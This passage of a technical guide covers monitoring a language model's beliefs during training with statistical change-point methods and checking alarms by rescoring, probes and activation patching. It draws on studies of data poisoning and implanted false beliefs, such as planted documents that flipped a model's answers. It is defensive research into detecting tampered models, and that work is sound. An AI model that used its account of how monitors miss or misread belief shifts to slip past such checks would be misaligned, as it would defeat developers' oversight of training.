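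Weighting doesn't make the date trustworthy either. For a steady trend, the weighted difference peaks at the middle checkpoint, which comes well before the middle of training when checkpoints are denser early on. This may partly explain the ruptures dates. Those dates fall on only five different checkpoints, so the settings may also have allowed few others. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett found that the largest value is still more likely to fall near the edges by chance, even after all candidate dates are put on a common scale. Candidates near an edge are less correlated with the rest, so they have more chances to produce a separate extreme value.

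The analysis is all retrospective, and Manna and colleagues' CUSUM returns a date even if nothing changed. The study therefore provides no evidence about how quickly a live monitor would have detected these changes or how often it would have raised a false alarm. It also covers only one training run, so the dates might differ with another random seed.

### Setting the limit for a run of fixed length

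For a run with a planned end, the natural target is the chance of any false alarm before that end. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, call this the finite-horizon false-alarm probability and set their CUSUM limit by resampling stretches of data without a change. A belief monitor could use the same approach:

1. Fix the number of checkpoints to monitor and the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With 200 checkpoints and a baseline of 20, that might be 180 and 5%.
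2. Collect unchanged score series from control statements, from quiet stretches of earlier runs at the same stage, and from repeated runs with different random seeds.
3. Build thousands of artificial series by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive readings. Keep complete runs from repeated seeds as they are.
4. Process each series exactly as the live monitor would, including the subtraction of controls and the estimation of a baseline from its first 20 readings.
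5. Record the highest value of S in each series, and set the limit that only 5% of them exceed.
6. Check the limit on unchanged series that played no part in setting it.

If there are too few old scores, developers can simulate series with the trend, correlation and noise they expect. They can generate as many series as they want, but the limit is accurate only to the extent that those assumptions are.

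Resampling in blocks preserves the correlation between readings except where blocks join. Moen and colleagues' software sets the default block length to the cube root of the series length, rounded down, which is five for 200 readings. With φ = 0.5, blocks of five give a long-run variance of about 2.2 instead of the correct 3, so the limit would be too low. Blocks of 20 give about 2.8. There are fewer distinct blocks to draw from when blocks are longer, but a few hundred control statements can make up for that. The same blocks of checkpoints should be used for every control, to preserve the noise the controls share.

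Repeating training with different seeds preserves all the patterns in the scores over time, including slow trends that no short block can contain, and Moen and colleagues' software accepts the resulting series directly. However, each seed requires the compute for another training run. Three seeds with 200 controls each provide 600 series but only three independent training histories, which is too few to show how often a rare training problem disturbs many scores at once.

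The choice of quiet stretches can also bias the limit. If developers discard every stretch in which scores wandered, they remove the natural variation that causes false alarms. It is better to exclude data for a known reason, such as a faulty batch, than because the chart looks untidy. Nie and Yue separate the training, calibration and evaluation data with gaps, so that correlated neighbours don't end up in different sets.

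Dividing the 5% equally among the checkpoints, known as the Bonferroni correction, would be simpler, but Martin and colleagues found it too strict for such overlapping tests. Their simulated cutoff detected more real changes while keeping false alarms near the target. It also barely depended on whether monitoring began after 30, 60 or 100 readings. That result is less reassuring for belief scores because the simulated readings were independent from day to day.

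If a run may continue past its planned end, developers can control the chance of a false alarm within any window of fixed length, as Martin and colleagues do, or use a limit that rises slowly with time. Moen and colleagues calibrated a rising limit to a 5% chance of a false alarm over 100 readings, and the rate stayed close to 5% even over 10,000. Their test used independent, normally distributed readings, so developers who expect an extension should still simulate the longer run with correlated scores.

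## Controlling false alarms across many beliefs

If developers run a CUSUM chart with a limit of 5 for each of the 1,000 statements in the running example, each unchanged statement has a 35% chance of raising a false alarm, so about 343 of the 980 unchanged statements will raise one. Even if the charts catch all 20 real shifts, only 5.5% of the 363 alarms will be real, with about 17 false alarms for each real one. Higher limits reduce false alarms, but the right limit depends on which errors matter, when developers read the results, and how strongly the beliefs move together.

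### Three ways to count errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the statements. The per-family error rate is the expected number of false alarms. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported changes that are false, with the share set to zero when the monitor reports nothing.

The table extends the earlier figures for two-sided CUSUM charts with k = 0.5. It assumes that the charts catch all 20 real shifts.

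| Chance of a false alarm per statement | Limit h | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Delay for 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.0 | 343 | 94% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 49 | 71% | 5.4 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 9.8 | 33% | 6.5 |
| 0.22% | 10.3 | 2.2 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 0.005% | 14.0 | 0.05 | Under 1% | 10.0 |

The family-wise rate suits an alarm that halts an expensive run, because even one mistake is costly. The expected number of false alarms suits a team with a fixed number of hours for checking alarms. The FDR suits a list of suspect statements that people will investigate anyway, because a few wrong entries do little harm. The criteria can differ greatly: in the fourth row, only 10% of alarms are false, but if the statements are independent, there is an 89% chance of at least one false alarm. When no statement changes, though, every alarm is false, so the FDR equals the family-wise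 rate.

Health-care regulators have faced this problem on a much larger scale. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a system that monitored over 200,000 indicators for excess deaths in England. They also show how to estimate what share of alarms are false without knowing which ones. In a comparison of 168 hospital trusts, 16 had changes in MRSA infection rates outside limits that should contain 95% of trusts. Chance alone would put about 8.4 outside, so roughly half of the 16 could be false alarms. By the same reasoning, they estimate that a third to a half of the hospitals one American system rated unusually good or bad were false positives.

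*National hospital mortality surveillance system* describes another English system, which has sent monthly mortality alerts for particular diagnoses and procedures since 2007. The system uses CUSUM charts with high thresholds, yet *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that chance alone could explain one in five alerts. The relative risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert, but some of that fall would have happened anyway, because more ordinary readings tend to follow unusually bad ones. Belief scores will behave the same way, so after a false alarm the score will probably recover whatever the developers do, and they may credit their fix for the recovery.

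### Stopping at the first alarm

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is the standard way to control the false discovery rate (FDR). It starts with a p-value for each statement, which is the chance of seeing evidence of a shift at least as strong as that observed if the belief has not changed. With K statements and a target FDR of q, it finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most qr/K, then reports the r statements with the smallest p-values. For 1,000 statements and a target of 10%, a statement reported alone needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, but 20 statements can be reported together if each has a p-value of at most 0.002.

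Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, apply this procedure to a set of CUSUM charts at every time step. Each chart's p-value is the probability that its sum would be at least as high at that time if the stream had not changed. The charts keep running after an alarm, with a cap on the sum, so they can show when a stream has returned to normal. In their example, a disturbance lasts from reading 20 to reading 60. The capped chart signals from reading 33 to 66, while an uncapped one keeps signalling until 86. Capped charts would suit a belief that shifts and later recovers.

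Their guarantee applies at any checkpoint chosen in advance, such as checkpoint 150. Developers are more likely to look when an alarm goes off, and that changes the error rate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the worst-case FDR is then one for any monitor with a finite average run length (ARL), whether the ARL is 100 checkpoints or 10,000. Such a monitor will eventually raise an alarm even if no statement ever changes, and someone who stops at that alarm will have a report containing only false discoveries.

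In their simulations of 100 unchanged streams with a 5% target, Gandy and Lau's method had an FDR of about 5% at each of three times fixed in advance. At the first alarm within 400 readings, the FDR was 91%, because small chances of error at many separate times had added up.

The theorem rules out a fixed FDR guarantee for a monitor with a finite ARL if monitoring can continue indefinitely. But a training run with a planned end may finish before a false alarm occurs, so a strict enough monitor can keep the FDR low even for someone who stops at the first alarm.

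### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose allowing more error the longer monitoring lasts. Their measure, error over patience (EOP), divides an error rate by the expected number of checkpoints monitored:

EOP = worst case of (error rate when monitoring stops / expected length of monitoring).

The worst case covers every possible set of change dates and every stopping rule that uses only past readings and stops after a finite expected number of checkpoints. If the EOP for the FDR is at most α, the FDR is at most α times that expected number. For a run of up to 200 checkpoints and a target FDR of 10%, developers would set α = 0.1/200 = 0.0005. The same bound on the EOP also guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α, or 2,000 checkpoints, for the whole set of statements.

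The method relies on e-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced in *E-detectors* (2023). An e-detector is a running measure of evidence, M, that starts at zero and is never negative. If nothing has changed, the expected value of M when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of checkpoints monitored. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, described earlier, is an example. While nothing has changed, its expected value rises by 1 at each checkpoint, reaching 200 after 200 checkpoints. Writing CUSUM's sum as a likelihood ratio rather than a logarithm also gives an e-detector.

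The reporting rule, called e-d-BH, has four steps:

1. Update M for each of the K statements.
2. Sort the values from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr).
4. Report the top r statements, or none if no value of r qualifies.

With K = 1,000 and α = 0.0005, the threshold is 2,000,000/r. Here is an invented example.

| Rank r | Value of M | Threshold | Meets it? |
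|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 | No |
| 2 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 700,000 | 666,667 | Yes |
| 4 | 450,000 | 500,000 | No |
| 5 | 410,000 | 400,000 | Yes |
| 6 | 90,000 | 333,333 | No |

The largest qualifying rank is 5, so the monitor reports the top five statements, including the first and fourth, although it would not have reported any of the five alone.

The proof is short. If the monitor reports N statements, each has M of at least K/(αN), which means that 1/N is at most αM/K. Each false report adds 1/N to the share of reports that are false. Adding these up gives

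false share ≤ (α/K) × (sum of M over the unchanged statements).

There are at most K unchanged statements, and the expected value of each M is at most the expected length of monitoring. The expected false share is therefore at most α times that expected length. This bound holds even if the statements are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

A simpler rule, e-d-Bonferroni, reports any statement with M above K/α, however many others have moved. It controls the expected number of false alarms, which is a stronger guarantee than FDR control. It also suits developers who keep a cumulative list of alarms, because the FDR guarantee covers only the statements currently above the threshold, and some of these may drop out later. With e-d-Bonferroni, each unchanged statement has at most a 200α/K chance of ever crossing the threshold in 200 checkpoints,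 so the expected number of false entries on the whole list is at most 0.1.

### Results with 100 streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed readings. Their error budget of 5% over 400 readings gives a threshold of 800,000/r. In one setting, 50 streams shifted by 0.5 SD at reading 101. The comparison included Gandy and Lau's procedure, both at its usual 5% level and at 5%/400, which allows for stopping at any of the 400 readings. It also included two Bayesian rules that were set up assuming half of the streams would change. The table covers each method's first report.

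| Rule | FDR, no changes | FDR, 50 changes | Real changes in the report | Readings from change to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 29 |
| CUSUM p-values, 5% | 91% | 62% | 1.2 | 12 |
| CUSUM p-values, 5%/400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38 |
| Bayesian, strict threshold | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 27 |
| Bayesian, average probability | 95% | 69% | 0.4 | 9 |

The delays in the last column exclude runs in which the first report came before the change, which is why the two error-prone methods look fast. Among the other three, e-d-BH is about nine readings faster than the adjusted p-value method and slightly slower than the strict Bayesian rule. When the changes came at reading 251 instead, e-d-BH was faster than both, because the Bayesian rule's prior gave late changes a lower probability.

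The first report included only about two of the 50 changed streams, so it is a poor measure of how widely a problem has spread. In a second experiment, monitoring continued until the rule was reporting 80% of the changed streams at the same time. On average, e-d-BH took 77 readings when 50 streams changed and 85 when ten did, while e-d-Bonferroni took 112 and 104. Separate charts with no correction for the number of streams took 68 and 61, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of runs with no changes, compared with 3.1% for each of the other two methods.

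### The rule with 1,000 statements

With the threshold of 2,000,000/r, the detection delay is, to first order, the logarithm of the threshold divided by the information per checkpoint, much as for a single CUSUM chart.

| Statements reported together | Threshold for each | Delay for 2 SD | Delay for 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 7.3 | 29 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 6.4 | 26 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 5.8 | 23 |

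A single 2 SD change takes about seven checkpoints to detect, and 20 simultaneous ones take about six. The formula ignores random variation but comes fairly close to the simulations. For detecting 80% of the changes, it predicts 92 readings when there are ten changes, compared with 85 in the simulations, and 79 readings when there are 50, compared with 77.

Monitoring more beliefs increases the detection delay slowly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of K. With the same error budget, a single statement would have a threshold of 2,000 and a delay of 3.8 checkpoints for a 2 SD fall. Going from one statement to 1,000 adds about 3.5 checkpoints, and going to 10,000 would add only about one more. For a 1 SD fall, going from one statement to 1,000 adds 14 checkpoints, which is a serious loss in a run of 200.

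The e-d-Bonferroni rule would take 7.3 checkpoints to detect any 2 SD change, which is 1.5 more than e-d-BH would take when 20 statements shift together. It seems the better choice when changes are large and few, since it is simpler and has a stronger guarantee. The advantage of e-d-BH grows when many beliefs shift slightly.

These delays apply when developers know the size and direction of the shift. Otherwise, they can run several e-detectors for each statement, each tuned to a different shift, and average them. This works because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, as Shin and colleagues show. With eight detectors, covering four sizes in each direction, the best-matched one has to reach eight times the usual threshold by itself. This adds about one checkpoint to the delay for a 2 SD shift and four for a 1 SD shift.

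Detecting a shift takes longer when neighbouring checkpoints have correlated readings. With a correlation of 0.5, the delays for a 2 SD fall increase from about 7 and 6 checkpoints to 22 and 17.

A poorly estimated baseline is worse still, because it can invalidate the guarantee. If the typical error of 0.22 SD in a 20-checkpoint baseline makes unchanged scores look low, a likelihood ratio tuned to a 2 SD fall has an expected value of 1.55 instead of 1. The product of these ratios over 20 unchanged checkpoints then has an expected value of about 6,600. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give a construction for normally distributed readings that stays valid when the unchanged average is anywhere at or below zero. Based on this, developers could subtract 0.44 SD, or two standard errors, from every x. This would cover the error in about 98% of baselines, but a 2 SD fall would count as only 1.56 SD and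 take 12 checkpoints to detect.

Assuming a normal distribution also matters more at such high thresholds, because the thresholds depend on how often extreme readings occur. A single faulty reading of 8.3 SD would push M above 2,000,000. But e-detectors don't require a known distribution. Shin and colleagues use one to detect an improvement in a basketball team's results during the 2014–15 season, assuming only that no game's points difference exceeds 80.

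For belief scores, a simple option is to replace the likelihood ratio with 1.5 for a reading below baseline and 0.5 for one above it. This is valid if noise is equally likely to push a score up or down, whatever has happened before. It also limits how much any single reading can contribute. But for a 2 SD fall, the log of M grows by only 0.38 per checkpoint instead of 2, so a change in only one belief would take about 38 checkpoints to detect. Such a detector makes more sense as a backup than as the main one.

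### Fixed times, priors and e-processes

Developers can use a lower threshold if they will read the results only at checkpoints chosen in advance. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, divide each Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by the number of checkpoints so far. In the running example, the threshold at checkpoint 100 would be 1,000,000/r, half that of e-d-BH. This would detect a 2 SD shift only about a third of a checkpoint sooner, which hardly seems worth losing the freedom to stop at the first alarm.

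Their method also lets developers drop statements they have already investigated and add new ones during a run. It is conservative. In a simulation with a 10% FDR target, 100 active sensors and some shared noise, the highest FDR at any time was 1.3%. A version that assumes independent readings over time and positive dependence between sensors had a maximum FDR of 8.1% and roughly halved the total delay. Correlated checkpoints would violate the assumption of independence over time.

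The simplest Bayesian procedure reports every statement whose probability of having changed exceeds 90%. Halme and Koivunen explain that using the same threshold for every statement controls the FDR on average over the assumed change dates. A more permissive rule requires only that the average probability of being unchanged, across all reported statements, stay below 10%. If three statements have 2%, 6% and 15% chances of being unchanged, the average is 7.7%, so this rule reports all three.

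The averaging rule performed very well when its prior was right. In simulations by Dandapanthula and Ramdas in which half of the streams changed, on dates drawn from the prior, the rule made its first report 26 readings after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH, and its FDR was 3.8%. When no streams changed, its FDR was 95%. Only 2% of statements change in the running example, so a prior under which half of them change would be badly wrong. Until developers have measured how often beliefs change, the e-detector rule is the safer way to choose which statements to report.

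An e-process offers stricter protection for monitoring with no planned end. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever monitoring stops. Applying the same ranking rule to e-processes, with a threshold of K/(qr), keeps the FDR at or below q at any stopping time. If nothing ever changes, the chance of ever raising an alarm is also at most q, so the ARL is infinite and there is no conflict with the theorem.

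Developers build an e-process by dividing a total weight of 1 among the possible start dates. One choice gives checkpoint j a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)), so later dates get less weight. A late change then needs more evidence to make up for its smaller weight. The table shows first-order delays when only one of 1,000 statements changes, with q = 0.1 and α = 0.0005.

| Checkpoint where the change begins | E-process, 2 SD | E-detector, 2 SD | E-process, 1 SD | E-detector, 1 SD |
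|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 28 | 29 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 37 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 46 | 29 |

The e-detector is equally fast at any date, but its FDR limit rises with time, from 10% for 200 checkpoints to 50% for 1,000.

When the run has a fixed end, developers can have the advantages of both. Giving each of 200 checkpoints a weight of 1/200 produces an e-process equal to M/200 plus the unused weight. Its threshold for M is within 200 of the e-detector's 2,000,000/r, so the two rules are practically the same, and the choice between them matters only if the run might be extended.

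### Beliefs that move together

Every training update adjusts parameters that many beliefs share, so the beliefs' scores are unlikely to be independent. The e-detector guarantee still holds when different statements' scores at the same checkpoint are correlated. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested it on 100 streams, 20 of which changed, with heavy-tailed noise and a correlation of 0.5 between streams. The FDR stayed well below 5%, and the rule eventually identified nearly all the changed streams.

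Dependence between one statement's past and another's future is more troublesome. If the second of two streams always shows the first one's next reading, someone who can see both could wait until the first is about to jump by chance, then stop just after it does. An e-detector valid for the first stream alone would no longer be valid. In training, noise in one geography question might show up in a related question a checkpoint later, giving a weaker form of the same advance warning.

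The guarantee therefore requires each detector to be valid given all the streams. While a statement is unchanged, the expected value of its next likelihood ratio must be at most 1 given every earlier score of every statement. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that this holds for evidence built up one reading at a time if new readings depend on the past only through something observed at the time, which in a training run might be the learning rate or data mixture. They say that most reasonable applications, including genomics, meet this condition.

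Training is a harder case because the parameters carry over from one checkpoint to the next, and the belief scores contain little information about them. A practical approach is to forecast each score from past scores for the statement, related statements and the controls, then apply the e-detector to the forecast errors. If past scores still help predict the errors in quiet stretches of earlier runs, the detectors aren't valid yet. Another option is to use functions called adjusters. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) shows that they can make an e-process valid when more information is available, but they discount the evidence, so detection would be slower.

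A valid FDR guarantee can still mislead when beliefs move together, because it holds on average over many possible runs and developers see only one. If nothing has changed, an FDR of 10% could mean that nine runs in ten have no false alarms and the tenth flags all 1,000 statements. A sudden burst of alarms is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent alarms. The main protection against false bursts is subtracting the movement of the controls.

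### When to group statements

Many alarms may have a single cause. Suppose a monitor reports shifts in a model's belief in 22 statements. Twenty of the statements concern one company, and belief in them did shift because of the same planted documents. The other two are unrelated false alarms. Only 9% of the alarms are false, but developers would open three investigations, and two would find nothing.

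It makes sense to group statements that the same data would probably shift, such as several facts about one company or paraphrases of one claim. Developers should choose the groups before training, because choosing them after seeing which statements moved together would exaggerate the evidence. The FDR then applies to groups, and a report is false only if the model's beliefs about all the statements in the group are unchanged.

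The safest way to combine the evidence is to average the e-detectors in each group. If the 1,000 statements form 100 groups of ten, the threshold for a lone group falls from 2,000,000 to 200,000. If only one member changes, its M must reach 2,000,000 to raise the average to 200,000, so a lone change takes no longer to detect than before. If all ten fall by 2 SD, each M needs to reach only about 200,000, which takes 6.1 checkpoints instead of 7.3. Averaging works however the members are correlated, as long as each detector is valid given all the streams.

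Averaging the scores instead of the detectors is faster when the whole group moves, but much slower when only one member does. With a correlation of 0.3 between members, the average of ten scores has an SD of 0.61. If all ten scores fall by 2 SD, the average falls by 3.3 of its own SDs, and detection takes two or three checkpoints. If only one score falls by 2 SD, the average falls by 0.33 of its SD, and detection would take over 200 checkpoints. Averaging scores therefore suits paraphrases of one claim, while averaging detectors is better for separate facts about one subject.

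### One alarm for the whole model

Sometimes developers need to know only that something has changed. If they would first respond to any alarm by pausing the run and inspecting the recent data, waiting for enough evidence that a particular belief has changed wastes time. A global alarm can instead combine weak evidence from many beliefs.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the two approaches on 50 independent streams with shifts of 0.4 SD. They set every method's ARL to about 1,000 readings. The table gives the average delay when no alarm came before the change.

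| Method | 5 streams change | 25 streams change |
|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH, which names the streams | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Sum of the CUSUM charts | 37.2 | 8.0 |
| Mixture that expects 10% of streams to change | 33.9 | 9.1 |

When half the streams changed, the global methods detected the change about three times as fast. Part of the mixture's speed came with more false alarms, since it raised an alarm before the change in about 9% of runs, compared with about 3% for the other two methods.

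The best global method depends on how many beliefs shift. In Halme and Koivunen's comparison on 100 streams, methods that suppress weak evidence from individual streams did best when few streams changed. A method that shrinks all the estimated shifts towards zero became more competitive as more streams changed.

In the running example, a rough calculation shows that a global alarm would help when many scores shift slightly. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scores fall by 2 SD at once. If their noise is independent, the average over all the statements falls by 1.3 of its own SDs, so the individual charts have the clearer signal. But if 200 scores each fall by 0.5 SD, the average falls by 3.2 of its SDs. A global chart could detect that in a few checkpoints, while the individual charts would take a large part of the run.

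Shared noise can eliminate this advantage. With a correlation of 0.1 between statements, the average over 1,000 is ten times as noisy as it would be if they were independent, and the second change shrinks from 3.2 SD to 0.3 SD. A global alarm is therefore useful only after developers subtract the controls, and they should set its limit by simulating all the statements together.

Developers can run both kinds of alarm with little added delay. If they split the 10% budget equally, the threshold for identifying changed statements doubles to 4,000,000/r, which delays detection of a 2 SD change by about a third of a checkpoint. The global alarm can then prompt them to save extra checkpoints and keep the recent training data while the individual detectors accumulate enough evidence to identify which beliefs have shifted.

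## Checking an alarm and testing the monitor

An alarm means a belief score has moved further than it usually would by chance. The belief may have changed, but the score can also move because training rearranged the model's activations, changed how the model answers questions, or briefly disturbed it. The checks below start with those that take the least effort, and developers can stop once the cause is clear.

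### Rescoring the flagged statement

The first check is to score paraphrases the monitor hasn't used, at both the flagged checkpoint and one from the baseline period. Alarms are more likely for statements whose readings happen to be low by chance, so the old wordings are a biased sample. New wordings remove the chance error that came from the phrasing but not the error that came from the checkpoint. With the noise figures used earlier (an SD of 0.30 from four wordings and 0.40 from the checkpoint), 64% of the noise variance would remain after rescoring.

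The formats should vary too. Churina and colleagues used ten, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, a negated true-or-false statement and a request for one word. Before poisoning, their model identified the object hockey players hit as a puck in every format. Afterwards it answered "ball" to the direct question and the true-or-false version. When the prompt demanded structured output or a plain yes or no, it often ignored the instruction and rambled. A monitor that used only the structured and yes-or-no formats would have confused a changed belief with a weaker ability to follow instructions.

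The next check uses the stored activations. If the frozen probe's score fell but a refitted or realigned probe classifies the statement as before, the representation has probably changed without a change in belief. But agreement between probes is weaker evidence than it seems. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified false claims as true even when the model asserted them only because of a persuasive system prompt, and the model stopped asserting those claims when challenged.

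The control statements show how widespread the movement is. If controls in the same format but on other subjects also move, the way the model answers has changed. If controls on the same subject move, there is a broader change in what the model knows, which may be real and worth investigating.

### Asking for consequences

A model can learn to repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues saw this with a technique that edits selected parameters directly. It often installed one aspect of a false claim, but the model didn't apply the claim in related tasks. Besides using the practical tasks described earlier, they tested for this by asking about something the claim would affect without mentioning the claim. For example, they asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries when the false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F. They also asked for rough estimates that depend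 on the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the claim, and they dropped the ambiguous answers.

Developers can ask the old and new checkpoints 40 such questions. If the number of answers that fit the false version rose from 2 to 14, and the questions were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 trials. Models in the middle of pretraining can't handle long tasks, but they can complete sentences. Developers could test the belief that Paris is the capital of France with the prompt "To watch a debate in the French parliament, take a train to".

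The model's answers may conflict. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet called the law false when asked to find errors in a text. It seems fairest to record such a case as a partial change. Asking the model to think for longer is unlikely to resolve the conflict, since reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens barely changed the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model with six implanted beliefs.

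Two further checks take little effort. One is to ask the model to justify its new answer. Churina and colleagues found that in the first 300 steps of poisoning, before the general breakdown described earlier, their model gave false but coherent justifications (helium "has 4 protons"). The other is to ask the same question in a second language. As their model's English answers moved to the planted falsehood, its Russian answers more often became unclear, so a belief can shift in one language but only weaken in another.

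### Dating the change

If the shift survives these checks, developers should score every saved checkpoint between the last normal reading and the alarm. If they saved too few, they can resume training from the nearest checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, and save more often. They should then apply a retrospective method to the fuller series.

Binary segmentation tries every split of the series and keeps the best one if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty, then repeats the search within each part. PELT instead finds the set of splits that minimizes

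squared distances of readings from their segment's average + penalty × number of changes,

and saves time by discarding dates that can no longer be part of the best answer. For the series that triggered the CUSUM alarm (0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 2.1, 1.6, 2.5), a change at checkpoint 4 reduces the squared distances by 5.0 and one at checkpoint 3 by 4.7. A common penalty, twice the natural logarithm of the number of readings, is 3.6 here. Both methods therefore accept one change and date it correctly, but only just.

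Binary segmentation and PELT can disagree about temporary shifts. Suppose ten readings at 0 are followed by five at 2 and ten more at 0. The best single split improves the fit by only 2.7, less than the penalty of 6.4 per change, so binary segmentation reports no change. PELT evaluates both changes together and detects them, because they improve the fit by 16, more than their total penalty of 12.9. PELT is therefore the better choice when a belief may have shifted and then returned to its earlier level.

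Neither method gives an interval for the change date, and the usual retrospective intervals are invalid after an alarm. They require the number of readings to be fixed in advance, but here the series ends because the latest readings were extreme. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, solve this by testing each possible date t. If t is right, no run of readings ending just before t should look strongly like the changed distribution, and no run starting at t should look strongly like the baseline. They measure both with likelihood ratios and keep t in the interval if the larger ratio is small enough.

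For the same six readings and an expected fall of 1 SD, the values for checkpoints 1 to 6 are 3.3, 2.5, 0.7, 1.5, 7.4 and 22. At the true date, each of the two ratios has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20, so a limit of 20 gives a 90% interval. This interval excludes only checkpoint 6. The full method raises the limit for dates that the detector would seldom reach without a false alarm, but this hardly matters so early. Six readings can therefore justify an alarm without narrowing down much when the change began.

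Longer series give better results, though the intervals remain wide. Saha and Ramdas tested a shift of 1 SD, which their CUSUM detector took about 13 readings to flag. Their intervals contained 9 to 12 dates on average when the method was given both distributions exactly, and 15 to 24 when it was given only a range for each mean. Between 91% and 98% of the intervals included the true date.

Those percentages leave out false alarms, for which no date is correct. Saha and Ramdas prove that when false alarms are counted, no interval confined to the readings so far can reach 90% if the detector has a finite average run length. If one alarm in five is false, a 90% interval may contain a real change-point after only 72% of alarms.

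*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a later method that needs no model of the scores. It ranks each reading among its neighbours and looks for ranks that are too consistently high or low. In one test, 399 white wines preceded a run of red ones, and the method put the start of the change no earlier than wine 387, with 90% confidence. Developers need such a lower limit for a rollback, because it identifies the last checkpoint they can reasonably treat as unaffected. But the method assumes that every order of the readings within each period is equally likely, which isn't true when there are trends or correlated checkpoints. The 2025 paper includes a version that suits belief scores better, because it sets its limits by simulation and allows dependent readings.

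### The data and the following checkpoints

An interval of ten checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, covers 10,000 steps of training data. Developers can search that data for documents that mention the statement's subject, count how often each answer appears, and compare the counts with those from an equally long earlier stretch. This requires a record of the documents used at each step.

Finding suspicious documents doesn't prove that they caused the shift. A stronger test is to resume training twice from a checkpoint before the interval, once without the suspicious documents and once without the same number of randomly chosen documents. If the belief shifts only in the second run, the suspicious documents very probably caused the original shift.

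As ordinary training continues, new readings may show whether the shift lasts, but only those taken after the alarm count. For a fall of 2 SD, the average of three new independent readings is on the correct side of the midpoint between the old and new levels 96% of the time. A fall of 1 SD needs twelve readings for the same accuracy, so waiting is a practical check only for large shifts.

### Activation patching

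The checks so far compare outputs or read activations. Activation patching changes the activations and observes the effect. Developers run the same prompt through the old and new checkpoints, copy the old checkpoint's activations at one layer and one token into the new checkpoint, and let it finish its calculation. A useful measure is

share restored = (patched score − new score) / (old score − new score).

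If the old score is 4.0, the new one −1.0 and the patched one 2.5, the patch reverses 70% of the drop. The information at that layer and token is therefore enough to restore most of the old preference. Using a probe alone wouldn't show this.

Churina and colleagues patched poisoned models at the last token of the prompt and counted a belief as rescued if its score returned to zero or above. At best, patching rescued 56.8% of flipped beliefs. It worked best in late layers (29 to 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model), and patching three neighbouring layers was not consistently better than patching the single best layer. Patches helped less when the model preferred the false answer more strongly.

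The late-layer result is weak evidence of where the stored fact changed. Near the top of the network, the activations at the last token almost determine the next word, so copying them comes close to copying the old model's answer. Churina and colleagues interpret the effects as evidence that those layers are involved in expressing a belief, not that they are necessary for it everywhere. Patching earlier layers at the tokens that name the subject would be a better test. A patch may also fail simply because the two checkpoints represent information differently. Patching some control statements shows whether the patch itself does harm.

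The following table gives the pattern to expect from each cause.

| Check | Changed belief | Moved representation | Changed answer format | Passing spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New paraphrases | Score stays low in most formats | Answer score normal | Low in some formats, normal in others | Low at the flagged checkpoint only |
| Frozen probe | Usually falls | Falls | Little change at the statement's own tokens | May fall, then recovers |
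| Refitted or realigned probe | Usually falls | Normal | Normal | May fall, then recovers |
| Controls | Steady, except on closely related subjects | Many probe scores move, answer scores don't | Those in the same format move | Often many move together |
| Consequences | Fit the new answer | Fit the old answer | Fit the old answer once the format allows | Fit the old answer at later checkpoints |
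| Later checkpoints | Shift lasts | Frozen probe stays off | Lasts while the format does | Back to baseline |
| Patching the subject's tokens | Restores much of the old preference | Little to restore | Restores little | Restores the score only at the spike |

Real cases will often match two columns, since a new stage of training can change both a belief and the answer format. In those cases, the consequences and the later checkpoints should count most.

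### Checks that need no belief probe

Some methods measure a model's behaviour as a whole. They can detect changes that nobody thought to write a statement about, but they are much less sensitive to a change in any one belief.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare an approved model with an updated one. Both answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the two models, and the test bets on its guesses:

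wealth = previous wealth × [1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)] / e^ε.

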